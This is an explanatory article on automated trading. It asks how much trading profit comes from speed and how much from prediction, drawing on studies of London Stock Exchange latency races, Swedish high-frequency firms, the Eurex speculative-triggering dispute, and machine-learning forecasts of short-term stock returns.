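# Prediction and speed as sources of trading profit, and the limits of machine learning on market data

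## What does it mean to profit from prediction or from speed?

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, currencies, futures and other financial assets without a person approving each order. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged most trades, but now almost all trading in the major markets is electronic, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) describe in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Automated trading firms range from high-frequency traders, who may hold a position for less than a second, to funds that hold theirs for months. Some of their profit comes from reacting sooner than anyone else to news that everybody can see, and some comes from forecasting prices better than other people do. How much comes from each is disputed and depends on how far ahead a trader is looking.

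### How an exchange matches orders

Most exchanges run a limit order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A limit order names an asset, a quantity, a direction and the worst price the trader will accept. If a new order to buy reaches the price of a standing offer to sell, the two trade at the standing offer's price. Otherwise the new order joins the list. Under price-time priority, the best-priced offer trades first, and among offers at the same price the oldest goes first. The exchange's computer processes the messages for each stock one at a time, in the order they arrive, so two traders can never tie.

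If a stock's highest standing offer to buy is 100.00 and its lowest standing offer to sell is 100.02, the spread is the difference, 0.02. A market maker is a trader who posts prices on both sides and earns the spread whenever one customer sells at 100.00 and another buys at 100.02. The danger is adverse selection. Some customers buy at 100.02 because they know more than the market maker or have noticed something sooner, and the market maker loses money to them.

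Latency is the delay between an event in the market and the arrival of a trader's order at the exchange. Around 2010, firms commonly measured it in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and by 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, they measured it in microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths). Firms reduce latency by placing their computers beside the exchange's, sending prices between cities over microwave links, and building trading rules into hardware instead of software. Low latency also helps market makers, who can cancel an outdated price before anybody trades against it and get near the front of the queue when a new price level opens.

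### How traders test a forecast

Forecasting starts from signals, which are numbers computed from data to predict price changes, such as the surplus of recent purchases over recent sales. A model combines many signals, using weights that fit past data, but a flexible model will also fit accidents of the past that never recur, which is called overfitting. The London trading firm XTX Markets compares the search for a real signal in prices to "trying to hear a whisper in a hurricane" and warns that AI is powerful enough to learn pure noise (*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making*, a 2026 presentation published by the Bank of Canada).

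The usual safeguard is out-of-sample testing, in which the researcher sets aside data that played no part in building or choosing the model and tests the forecasts only on those data. A common measure is the out-of-sample R², the percentage by which the model's total squared error is lower than that of always forecasting the average return (percentage price change). If the total squared error is 100 for the average and 98 for the model, the out-of-sample R² is 2%. If the model's error is 103, the R² is minus 3%, which means the average was the more accurate forecast.

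Traders usually judge a whole strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually calculated per year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 2. A strategy based on good forecasts can still lose money, and so have a poor Sharpe ratio, if trading on each forecast costs more than the forecast is worth.

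### One stock, three trades

Suppose first that the news about the stock quoted at 100.00 to 100.02 comes from the futures market. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and contracts on a stock index often move a moment before the individual stocks do. When the index future jumps, every professional trader can work out that the stock is now worth 100.05, but for an instant the old offer to sell at 100.02 is still in the book. The first buyer to reach it gains 0.03 a share at the market maker's expense, while a rival who knew the same thing but whose order arrives a few microseconds later gets nothing. The market maker is also racing to cancel the offer. This kind of profit is called latency arbitrage. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunity as so "mechanical and obvious" that capturing it is mainly a contest in speed, and they estimate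 that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

Now suppose the futures market is quiet. Most of the last hundred trades in the stock were purchases, and far more shares are waiting to be bought at 100.00 than are for sale at 100.02. Based on similar moments in the past, a model estimates a 70% probability that both quotes will rise by 0.05 within a few seconds and a 30% probability that both will fall by 0.02. A trader who buys at 100.02 will have to sell at the lower of the two quotes, and so will either gain 0.03 by selling at 100.05 or lose 0.04 by selling at 99.98. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.03 minus 0.3 × 0.04, or 0.009 a share. At even odds the same trade would lose 0.005 a share on average, so the forecast is profitable only if it is accurate enough to cover the spread.

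A market maker with the same forecast can use it more cheaply by withdrawing the offer at 100.02 before the likely rise and leaving the bid at 100.00. *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues, 2022) notes that forecasts of direction are useful for both aggressive trading and passive market making. Forecasts of timing also matter, because a market maker with an order in the queue needs some idea of how long it will take to reach the front.

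In the third version, an analyst has spent a month studying the company's suppliers and customers, and concludes that next quarter's earnings will be well above what other investors expect. The analyst thinks the stock will trade at 104 after the announcement. Buying at 100.02 would then earn 3.98 a share. If the price rises to 100.05 before the order arrives, the trade would earn 3.95. The 0.03 difference, which was the entire profit in the futures trade, is less than 1% of the profit here. The analyst can take days to buy, but must do so before the announcement and before somebody else reaches the same conclusion and starts buying.

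### Public signals and private information

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) gave economists a precise way to separate these trades. It defines latency arbitrage as profit from public signals, which many participants see and understand at essentially the same time. Older market theories, from the 1980s, dealt with profit from private information, which only some traders have. Surprisingly, information that everybody has can also be worth money, purely because the exchange handles orders one at a time. Even if six traders see the futures jump at the same instant and respond with identical equipment, one of them gets the 0.03. Over many such races, each would average 0.005 a share.

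A trader earns a speed profit by being first to act on a public signal, and a prediction profit by acting on a private estimate of future prices, meaning one that rivals do not have. Such an estimate does not require inside information or secret data. In an order-flow forecast, for example, the trades and quotes are available to anyone who pays for the feed, and only the model's inference from them is private.

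We can check whether a profit comes from prediction or from speed by asking whether it would survive on a different kind of exchange. Budish and colleagues proposed replacing the continuous order book with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. Under that rule, the market maker in the futures trade usually has time to withdraw the old offer. Any trader who still wants the stock has to outbid others who also know it is worth 100.05, which pushes the price up to about 100.05 and eliminates the profit. The analyst keeps almost all of the profit, because nobody else is bidding the price towards 104. The order-flow trade also keeps most of its profit, but loses some because the forecast is only useful for a short time and the wait takes up part of it.

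Both kinds of trade are adverse selection for the market maker on the losing end, and a loss of 0.03 is the same whether it comes from prediction or from speed. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) model both risks in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* and find that the importance of each depends on the details of the market's design. In their model, batch auctions beat the continuous order book when there are no privately informed traders, the setting where the case for auctions is simplest.

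A private forecast becomes something like a public signal when a competitor can make the same forecast. Suppose a second firm builds the same order-flow model. Both firms now compute the same 70% probability from the same data, and whichever finishes first buys the shares at 100.02. The order-flow trade has become a race, like the futures trade. Computing a forecast sooner is an advantage in both prediction and speed. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found that even a small artificial delay in the data sharply reduced the accuracy of their short-term forecasts.

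Speed and information are connected because most information is time-sensitive, as the finance scholar Bart Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. A trader who waits may find that someone else with the same information has already traded on it and moved the price. In *Speed Acquisition*, Yueshen and Shiyang Huang model investors who can pay for speed, information or both. When both technologies are poor, an improvement in one makes investors want more of the other, but when both are advanced, this relation can reverse, so that faster connections reduce the demand for information. The result is theoretical, and Yueshen says it needs more empirical evidence, but it suggests that the balance between speed and prediction may shift as the technology improves.

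The overlap also makes it hard to divide a firm's profit between prediction and speed. A firm might earn 10 million a year with a fast network and a forecasting model together, 2 million with only the network, and 1 million with only the model on a slow connection. Removing the model would cost the firm 8 million, and removing the network would cost it 9 million. Crediting each with the loss from its removal would therefore assign 17 million in credit for a 10 million profit. The firm earns 7 million of that profit only when it has both, so that amount can't be credited to either one alone.

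### Other ways to earn money from trading

Some of the oldest sources of trading income are neither speed nor prediction. The spread is partly a fee that customers who want to sell immediately pay the market maker for being available to trade. The market maker can earn this fee without forecasting anything, as long as its losses to better-informed and faster traders are smaller than the fees it collects. In the example, one loss of 0.03 to a faster buyer cancels the spread earned on one and a half round trips.

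Traders also earn money for bearing risk. A market maker who buys from a customer may see the price fall before finding a buyer, and will want to be paid for that risk. *Currencies flow market-maker of the year* (2017), a profile by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that XTX Markets held positions for more than ten minutes on average in the major currencies and for twenty minutes in emerging-market ones, at a time when many high-frequency firms passed their risk on immediately. Holding a position that long gives a good forecast time to earn a profit, but it also gives the price time to move against the firm. Profit alone therefore doesn't show whether the firm forecast well or was paid for bearing risk.

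Access to customers' orders is also worth money. Retail investors seldom know anything the market maker doesn't, so their orders carry little adverse selection and trading firms compete to handle them. Dealing directly with known counterparties has a similar appeal. In its presentation, XTX Markets expects the firms that spend most on market making to move business from the main exchanges, where their orders leak information, to private trading with counterparties they trust.

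### The case for prediction

The claim that prediction now matters more than speed comes largely from trading firms themselves. In Bloomberg's *Tiny Bank-Beating Trading Firm Doesn't Use Any Human Traders* (2016), XTX Markets said that it relied more on smarts than speed and focused on mathematical models instead of microwave networks. "We're not a latency-sensitive firm," its co-chief executive Zar Amrolia told Risk.net. Ten years later, the firm attributes its advantage to the accuracy of its pricing and price predictions, which it pursues with tens of thousands of specialised AI chips. XTX has an interest in this account, because it has campaigned for speed bumps, small delays that exchanges impose on incoming orders, which would hurt its faster competitors. Its early statements were also about currency trading, and Amrolia told Bloomberg that the real test would be competing with high-frequency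 traders in other markets, particularly in the United States.

Firms known for speed have also been moving toward longer holding periods. Hudson River Trading, a New York high-frequency firm, increasingly holds positions for days and even weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025). Tower Research's *Beyond Speed* describes another high-frequency firm's expansion into longer horizons over more than a decade, and gives shrinking margins in high-frequency trading as one reason. Longer holding periods leave more room for forecasting, but Hudson River's move away from pure speed also added income from taking on more risk and handling more orders from retail brokers.

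Aït-Sahalia and colleagues extend the argument to high-frequency firms, the fastest traders. They think it implausible that these firms could earn such large and steady profits from intermediation or "as a reward for speed alone", without some ability to predict the direction of orders or prices. Their example is Virtu Financial, which reported in 2014 that it had lost money on only one day out of 1,238. They infer this ability from how profitable the firms are, in the introduction to a study of something else, and Virtu's record has other possible explanations. A firm that wins thousands of small races to trade first each day, or collects thousands of small spreads, would also rarely have a losing day. And every high-frequency firm could have some ability to predict even if most of their profit would vanish on a slower connection.

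## How much do traders earn from being first?

Profit from pure speed is easier to measure than profit from prediction, because the exchange sends an error message to each trader who loses a race to trade first. Economists have counted these messages on the London Stock Exchange and estimated how much the winners gained.

### Why the first order gets everything

In the earlier example, a jump in index futures made a stock worth 100.05 while an old offer to sell at 100.02 was still in the book. Suppose five firms try to buy at 100.02 while the market maker tries to cancel the offer, and all six are equally fast. Gateways check their six messages, and a sequencer then puts them into a single line for the matching engine, the program that carries out trades.

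If the market maker's cancellation is processed first, the offer disappears and the five buyers get nothing. If a buyer's order is first, that buyer gets the shares, and the cancellation and the other four orders fail. Each message has one chance in six of being first, so the market maker loses the 0.03 in five races out of six. With twenty buyers, it would lose in twenty races out of twenty-one.

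In most markets, competition would reduce a profit like this because somebody would offer a better price, but here a better price doesn't help. A firm willing to pay 100.04 still trades at the standing price of 100.02 if it arrives first, and gets nothing otherwise. It can improve its chances only by arriving sooner. Economists call this an arms race because if all six firms buy faster equipment, each is back to one chance in six of earning the same 0.03.

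Market makers recover their losses by charging everybody a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues use a break-even equation from earlier theory, which in simplified notation is:

I × h = (P + Q) × L(h)

Here h is half the spread, which the market maker earns from each ordinary investor, and I is the number of those investors per hour. P and Q are the numbers of times per hour that the stock's value jumps because of public news and private information, respectively, and L(h) is the market maker's average loss per jump. If each hour brings 40 investors, 10 public jumps and 10 private jumps, and each jump moves the value by 0.06, the market maker breaks even with a half-spread of 0.02. It earns 40 × 0.02 = 0.80 from investors and loses 20 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 0.80 on the jumps.

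That calculation is for a slow market maker, which never cancels in time. A fast one sometimes does, but in the model it charges the same spread, because a firm that posts the offer gives up the chance to win the race to buy it.

### What a batch auction would change

The frequent batch auctions described earlier would make a small head start almost worthless. If the exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than the market maker can gain from its speed only when news breaks in about the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Otherwise the market maker has time to cancel its quotes. Even when it doesn't, buyers bid against each other in the auction until the profit is gone.

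In the equation, the auction removes P and leaves Q. The market maker still loses to people with private information, but no longer to people who read the same news a few microseconds earlier. In the example, the break-even half-spread falls from 0.02 to 0.012, because 40 × 0.012 and 10 × 0.048 both equal 0.48. How far real spreads would fall depends on how often market makers lose to public news.

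### Finding races in failed orders

Early estimates each covered a single type of trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim valued the race to profit from price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index at about $75 million a year, but nobody knew what all the other such trades were worth. The usual market data didn't help because they record only changes to the limit order book, so they omit orders that arrive too late to change it.

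Aquilina and colleagues obtained the missing records through the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, which used its legal powers to request them from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover the stocks in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British companies, on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. A single clock timestamped the messages at the outer edge of the exchange's network, the point after which a trader's own speed no longer matters.

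The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent orders or cancellations at the same time for the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to succeed, at least one had to fail, and at least one had to be trying to trade rather than cancel. Their main method treated two messages as simultaneous only if the second came too soon to be a response to the first. The window was the time the exchange took to report the first message's outcome plus the 29 microseconds that the quickest traders needed to react to a report. It averaged about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500.

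Stocks in the FTSE 100, which contains the hundred largest companies, averaged 537 races per day, or about one per minute. The smaller companies in the FTSE 350 averaged 70. Coincidence can't explain these counts, because if messages arrived at random, a typical FTSE 100 stock would have only one or two pairs of potentially competing messages within 200 microseconds of each other per day.

The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first losing message reached the exchange before the winning one, but small random delays inside the gateways reversed the order. A FTSE 100 stock's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

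### What the races were worth

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best bid and offer ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick per share (a tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows), or roughly £2 in total. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade was losing money one second later. The news that sets off a race is therefore a good but imperfect signal of where the price is going.

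Six firms won 82% of the FTSE 100 races. They also sent the first losing message in about 85% of them, as one would expect if a few firms of similar speed took turns winning. Four of the six mainly took other traders' outdated offers, and traded about five times as much that way as through their own offers. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the shares traded in races. They tried to cancel in under 8% of the races in which they had an offer at stake, compared with 35% for the top six, probably because they had already traded by the time they knew the offer was out of date.

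The prizes added up to about £132,000 a day on this one exchange. That is 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading, or about £42,000 on every £1 billion traded. Aquilina and colleagues call this the latency arbitrage tax, since market makers pass the cost on to other traders. The tax is 0.53 basis points when divided by the value of trading outside races only. They calculate that a market design that eliminated the races would cut the cost of trading by about 17%.

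All these results depend heavily on how long a window the researchers allow for a race. A longer window includes competitors with slower equipment, but also increases the risk of counting a trader who was reacting to something else. The table gives the results for all 350 stocks.

| Maximum gap between messages | Share of trading value in races | Share of price impact in races | Tax on all trading (basis points) | Fall in trading costs without races |
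|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 13% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method (about 200 on average) | 21% | 31% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 47% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 62% | 0.74 | 42% |

### From London to $5 billion

The researchers estimated global race profits by multiplying the London tax by the value of stock trading worldwide. They treated the tax as constant because daily trading value explained 81% of the variation in race profits over the 43 days. Applying 0.42 basis points to the volumes that stock exchanges reported for 2018 gives $4.8 billion, which implies a total volume of about $114 trillion. A second version, which also allows for how much prices moved, gives $4.7 billion. Using the lowest and highest taxes in the table gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

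Almost three-fifths of the total comes from three American exchange groups, although the study measured no races in the United States. American stocks trade on many competing exchanges, so a price change on one can start a race on all the others, and the true tax there may be higher than in London. The calculation doesn't account for this, and it leaves out futures, bonds, currencies, options and the private electronic venues known as dark pools. However, some exchanges' figures include opening and closing auctions, which have no races, and this pushes the total up.

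The measurements are now more than ten years old. The version that Aquilina and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022 has the same main estimates as their working paper. They put the prize at about $7 billion for 2020, but that figure applies relationships measured in 2015 to trading conditions in 2020. Faster equipment doesn't necessarily make the estimates obsolete, since in theory the prize stays the same when everyone speeds up. Other changes in the market could have raised or lowered the tax.

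### The other 69% of price impact

Price impact, the usual measure of adverse selection, is how far the midpoint moves in a trader's direction after a trade. This study measured it over ten seconds, and trades in races accounted for 31% of it. It would be a mistake to attribute the other 69% to traders who had predicted the price, mainly because price impact isn't profit.

Someone who buys immediately pays half the spread above the midpoint, and makes money only if the midpoint then rises by more than that. In FTSE 100 races, the average half-spread was 3.18 basis points and the average price impact was 5.11, so the winner gained 1.93 basis points on average. Outside races, the half-spread was 3.29 and the price impact only 3.15. The average trader who took an offer outside a race therefore had a small loss ten seconds later, even though these trades produced most of the total price impact.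 Some of these traders surely had good forecasts, but the average combines their gains with the losses of investors who simply wanted to buy or sell.

Ten seconds is also too short to capture most forecasting profit. The analyst who expects a stock to reach 104 after an earnings announcement would show almost no gain by this measure. A market maker who uses a forecast to withdraw an offer early would not count as a winner either, because no trade takes place.

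Some of the 69% probably came from speed. If the fastest firm is far enough ahead, its rivals see from the order book that they are too late and send nothing. Without a failed message, the method detects no race. Widening the window to 3 milliseconds catches some slower rivals and doubles the racing share to 62%. Conversely, some of the 31% may have come from prediction, because a forecast shared by several firms produces a race just as a jump in the futures does. In about 14% of races, the best price in the stock's own order book had changed in the previous 100 microseconds, which suggests that several firms were drawing the same inference from the order book at once.

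### Are the fastest firms also the best forecasters?

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) tracks firms' overall results, whereas the London study measures prizes. It uses the Swedish financial regulator's records of trades in 25 large stocks from 2010 to 2014. The researchers identified 16 high-frequency firms and estimated each one's reaction time from cases in which somebody traded against the firm's standing order and the firm then sent an aggressive order. They used a value near the fast end of each firm's reaction times to reflect how quickly it could react.

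A firm's speed rank mattered more than its absolute speed. After adjusting for how long firms held shares and how much inventory they carried, Baron and colleagues estimated that a firm outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in trading revenue. Being in the top five added about 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600, which brought the fastest firm's revenue to nearly five times that of a firm outside the top five. The estimates are imprecise, and the 24,600 figure has a standard error of about 12,200. Once the researchers accounted for rank, a firm's reaction time in microseconds had no clear effect on revenue.

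We would expect that pattern if only the winner of a race made money. The trend over time also fits, since the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, while the high-frequency firms' combined revenue showed no lasting decline. This gives some support to applying the London tax estimate to later years.

But a firm that can build the fastest system can probably also hire the best researchers, so its revenue might come from better forecasts rather than speed. In their main results, Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms traded much more than the others but earned no clearly higher revenue per krona traded, which suggests that they caught more opportunities without judging each one any better. This is weak evidence, because revenue per krona is very noisy. The very fastest firm earned an estimated 58 kronor or so more per million traded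 than the rest of the top five, a difference that is not statistically solid but is as large as the median firm's entire margin. The top five's aggressive trades also had about 16% more price impact than other firms' trades, and either better forecasts or earlier arrival would produce that difference.

A better test comes from two upgrades to colocation, the service that lets firms keep their computers beside the exchange's. The Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in March 2011 and again in September 2012. Not every firm upgraded immediately, so some moved up the speed ranking and others moved down. Baron and colleagues compared each firm's results in the month before an upgrade with those in the second month after. Average daily results rose from about 9,500 kronor to 52,800 for the three firms that moved up the ranking, and from 31,600 to 32,800 for the four that moved down.

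Because the test compares each firm with its own past, a lasting advantage in forecasting can't explain the difference, but a new one could. Firms chose whether to upgrade, and a firm with a promising new model has more reason to pay for a faster connection. The researchers also sorted firms by how their measured reaction times changed, so a firm that had rewritten its trading software could count as faster too. The firms that rose had negative average revenue per krona traded in the month before, so some of their improvement may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. With only seven firms to study, Baron and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive".

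The upgrades are good evidence against the idea that the fast firms were simply cleverer all along. But even a much larger experiment of this kind would show only that speed raises revenue, not whether the extra revenue came from reacting faster to public news (latency arbitrage) or from acting sooner on private forecasts. Short-term forecasts lose accuracy with delay, so a faster connection makes them worth more too.

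The Swedish figures also help interpret the $5 billion estimate. The 16 firms' combined revenue from all trading in these stocks was between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of other investors' trading volume, depending on the half-year. That is less than the 0.53 basis points that Aquilina and colleagues attribute to races alone. The markets and definitions differ, but the gap may be partly because the London total includes every prize, even those that one fast firm takes from another. In the Swedish totals, such gains and losses cancel out. About a third of the trading in London's FTSE 100 races was between the top six firms. The $5 billion is therefore the amount that firms compete for, which is more than the fast firms' combined profit. They also have to pay for their networks and engineers out of what they win.

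### A dispute over a few nanoseconds

By 2025, the leading firms at Eurex, the German derivatives exchange owned by Deutsche Börse, were competing over billionths of a second. The company's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that around ten participants could react in the most active products within about 40 nanoseconds of the minimum time the exchange's system allows. Deutsche Börse cuts the cables to its customers' computers so that their lengths differ by no more than 35 centimetres, which keeps differences in signal travel time to within 1.75 nanoseconds.

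A firm can gain by starting to send an order before it knows whether it wants to trade. Market data arrive in packets, one bit after another. The first bits show only that a packet is coming, and the price and quantity can follow up to 100 nanoseconds later. Eurex's network switches start forwarding an order before it has fully arrived, and the order gets its place in the queue when its first bytes arrive. So a firm starts sending an order as soon as a packet appears, reads the rest of the packet while the order is being sent, and then either completes the order or changes its address to one where the exchange will discard it. Deutsche Börse calls this speculative triggering, and Eurex has offered a discard address since 2020 to keep abandoned orders out of its trading system.

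Mosaic Finance, a Paris trading firm, alleges that some rivals go further. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic says these rivals send millions of malformed message fragments per second, all day, before any market data arrive. When a real packet comes, the start of an order is already on the wire and the firm only has to add the rest. Eurex limited each connection to 30,000 frames (complete network messages) per second, but Mosaic says Eurex's monitoring missed the fragments because they were not frames. Mosaic calls the practice corrupted speculative triggering, and claimed in Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025) that it had gone on for three years.

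Mosaic put the advantage at 3.2 nanoseconds. It tried the technique in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024, and says it arrived first 28% of the time in futures on the DAX, the main German share index, up from 7%. From this it calculated that it was missing €75 million a year in revenue. Later laboratory tests suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel two metres.

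A fourfold increase is plausible when ten firms are within 40 nanoseconds of each other, but the €75 million is harder to accept. An interested party projected it from ten sessions, and it exceeds the roughly £60 million a year that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for all races in British shares combined. Futures races may be worth much more than share races, since futures prices often move first. Even so, the advantage would shrink once rivals used the same technique.

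Eurex denies that anyone broke its rules. It permits what it calls advanced speculative triggering, and says that the frame limit does not cover bytes sent ahead of a frame. It also says that its checks have found no abuse and that the practice accounts for a minor share of trading. Mosaic asked a court in Wiesbaden to order the exchange's supervisor to intervene. In December 2024 the court ruled that Mosaic had no standing, because the supervisor acts in the public interest and not on behalf of individual firms. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority in February 2025.

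Eurex later announced that from 20 April 2026 its limits would apply to all packets, including irregular patterns that its frame count had left out. The thresholds stayed at 30,000 per second and 600,000 per minute. In Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, market participants said that the change would end use of the technique, and that reaction times afterward would show whether it had. Eurex replied that it was only clarifying existing limits and was not prohibiting advanced speculative triggering.

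Other exchanges took up the issue before the new limits were due to start. In early 2026, Global Trading reported that the New York Stock Exchange had taken a tougher line than Eurex, and that Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, had joined New York and Hong Kong in clarifying a ban. Cboe's proposed rule would have required every order to have a legitimate purpose, and PolicyRisk lists intentionally malformed data among the examples of prohibited conduct. Cboe said it was only writing down what was already forbidden, and tried to adopt the rule through a procedure that needs no prior public comment, as the law firm Katten explains in *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, suspended the rule on 20 March 2026. Two industry groups, one representing trading firms, objected that the rule's scope was unclear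 and that it could have unintended consequences, but Cboe largely defended it.

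## Does a short-term forecast have value without speed?

Stock returns over the next few seconds are much easier to predict than returns over days or months, but the forecasts become outdated so quickly that a slow trader can make very little use of them. The most detailed evidence comes from Aït-Sahalia and colleagues, who measured how well machine learning forecasts the prices of large American stocks and how much accuracy the forecasts lose with each delay.

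### Predicting the next five seconds

The researchers used every trade, and every change in the best bid and offer, for the 101 stocks in the S&P 100 index over the 505 trading days of 2019 and 2020. Their main target was the five-second return:

return = (average price of trades in the next five seconds ÷ current midpoint) − 1

They started with 13 predictors. Some describe how busy trading is, such as the number of trades and the size of the largest one. Others describe its direction, including recent returns, the surplus of purchases over sales, and the difference between the number of shares waiting at the best bid and at the best offer. The rest cover turnover and trading costs, such as the spread. The researchers calculated each predictor for the last tenth of a second, the tenth before that, and seven longer windows reaching back as far as 25.6 seconds, which gave them 117 inputs.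 In the later version, published in *Management Science*, they added two measures of volatility, for a total of 135 inputs.

They relied mainly on two methods, LASSO and a random forest. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which reduces the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. A random forest averages the predictions of decision trees, in this case 100, each of which sorts the data by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. For each day, they fitted the models to the previous five trading days and tested them on that day's data. The benchmark was the average return in the test data, which no trader could have known in advance, so it was slightly harder to beat than an average of past returns.

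For the median stock, the out-of-sample R² was 10.5%, and the forecasts got the direction right about 64% of the time. The R² was positive for every stock and fell only slightly during the market crash of early 2020. For returns over 30 seconds, the median R² was about 4%. Neural networks did about as well as LASSO, but ordinary regression without a penalty overfitted badly. The best predictors were the imbalance between recent purchases and sales and the recent return, followed by the imbalance between the bid and the offer. For all three, data from the last tenth of a second was the most informative.

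Some of this predictability may be impossible to trade on, because the forecast target compares trade prices with the midpoint. If the next few trades are all purchases at the offer, their average price is above the midpoint, and the five-second return is positive even if the bid and offer don't move. A trader who predicted this and bought at the offer would gain nothing.

The problem should be worst in cheap stocks, where the minimum price step of one cent is large relative to the price, and these stocks did have the highest scores. The R² was 48% for Ford, whose shares averaged $8.10, and 39% for General Electric, at $9.00, while most stocks traded at around $100 or more and scored between 5% and 15%. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues give other reasons for this pattern. A one-cent move is a bigger event in a cheap stock, and more orders wait at the best bid and offer, where the imbalance between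 them is easy to measure. They also report that other definitions of the return gave similar results.

### Ten milliseconds later

A forecast's lifespan, meaning how long it keeps its value after a trader computes it, can be much shorter than the period the forecast covers. The researchers measured this lifespan for Intel, a fairly typical stock in the index, by leaving a gap between the last data the model could use and the start of the five seconds it had to predict. The R² fell from 14% with no gap to 2.5% with a gap of 10 milliseconds.

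The result is similar for other stocks. In the *Supplemental Material for “How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?”*, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduces the average R² across all stocks and days from 12% to 2%. The R² falls more on calm days, from 12.8% to 1.8%, than on volatile days, from 11.0% to 2.2%. Among stocks with narrow spreads, it falls from 9.7% to 1.3%.

Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look, but this decline takes minutes rather than milliseconds. Intel's returns were predictable only up to about three minutes ahead, though the working paper's introduction puts the limit at five.

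Forecasts like these probably lose their value quickly because other firms make them from the same data and trade on them. Order splitting may also explain some of the loss. Traders often split a large order among several exchanges, so its parts show up as a burst of trades in the same direction. The first trade predicts the others, but the others may be done before anyone can respond.

The figures without a delay therefore apply to a trader who reacts instantly, which no firm can do. But the fastest firms have better data than the researchers did, including orders further from the best price and direct feeds from each exchange. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what such a firm could predict.

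The researchers also simulated the opposite of a delay by giving the model a hint about whether purchases or sales would dominate the next five seconds. A fast firm might get such a hint from futures prices, or from what happens to its own orders on other exchanges. With the most accurate hint, the model's R² for Intel rose from 14% to 27%, and its directional accuracy from 68% to 79%. They take no position on whether anyone can actually get such hints.

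At this horizon, speed and prediction are complements, because each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a better model raised Intel's R² by a fifth at every delay. A firm that reacts instantly would gain 2.8 percentage points, from 14% to 16.8%, while a firm that is 10 milliseconds late would gain only half a point, from 2.5% to 3%. With the better model, removing the delay would add 13.8 points instead of 11.5. A slow firm therefore has little reason to hire better researchers for this kind of forecast, and a fast firm without a model cannot make the forecast at all.

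### Information that lasts all day

Private information can last much longer than a forecast made from public data. In *News Trading and Speed*, Foucault, Hombert and Roşu (2016) model a trader with both advantages and calculate how much of the profit comes from each.

Their model has one informed trader, one dealer who sets the price, and other investors who trade for unrelated reasons. The informed trader starts the day knowing more than the dealer about what the asset is worth, and then privately observes every change in its value. The dealer receives news about the same changes, but with some error. A fast trader can place an order just before the dealer adjusts the price to each piece of news, while a slow trader's order arrives just after. In simplified notation, the trader's best strategy at each moment is:

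order = β × (true value − dealer's price) + γ × latest change in value

Foucault and colleagues call the first term value trading, which exploits the gap between the price and the asset's real worth, a gap that closes gradually over the day. The second term, news trading, exploits the price change that will follow the next piece of news. The two can conflict. If the latest change is positive but the asset is still overpriced, the fast trader buys just before the news and sells later.

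For a slow trader, γ is zero because the dealer's price already reflects the news when the order arrives. Speed alone isn't enough either, because the price doesn't react to news that gives the dealer no information, so even the fastest trader has nothing to trade ahead of. A fast trader does less value trading than a slow one, because each news trade reveals some of the trader's private information.

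In Foucault and colleagues' example, the fast trader earns 86.75% of the profit from value trading, but this share depends on the assumptions. The table shows what their formulas give for that case and two others. The first two columns are standard deviations, and the profits are in the model's own units.

| Dealer's initial uncertainty about the value | Error in the dealer's news | Slow trader's profit | Fast trader's profit | Share of fast trader's profit from value trading |
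|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 68% |
| Close to 0 | 0 | Close to 0 | 0.50 | Close to 0% |

When the trader knows much more than the dealer, speed adds only about 5% to the profit. When the trader starts out knowing no more than the dealer and the dealer's news is perfect, all of the profit comes from speed. The forecasts for Intel are closer to the second case, because other firms can compute them from the same data almost immediately.

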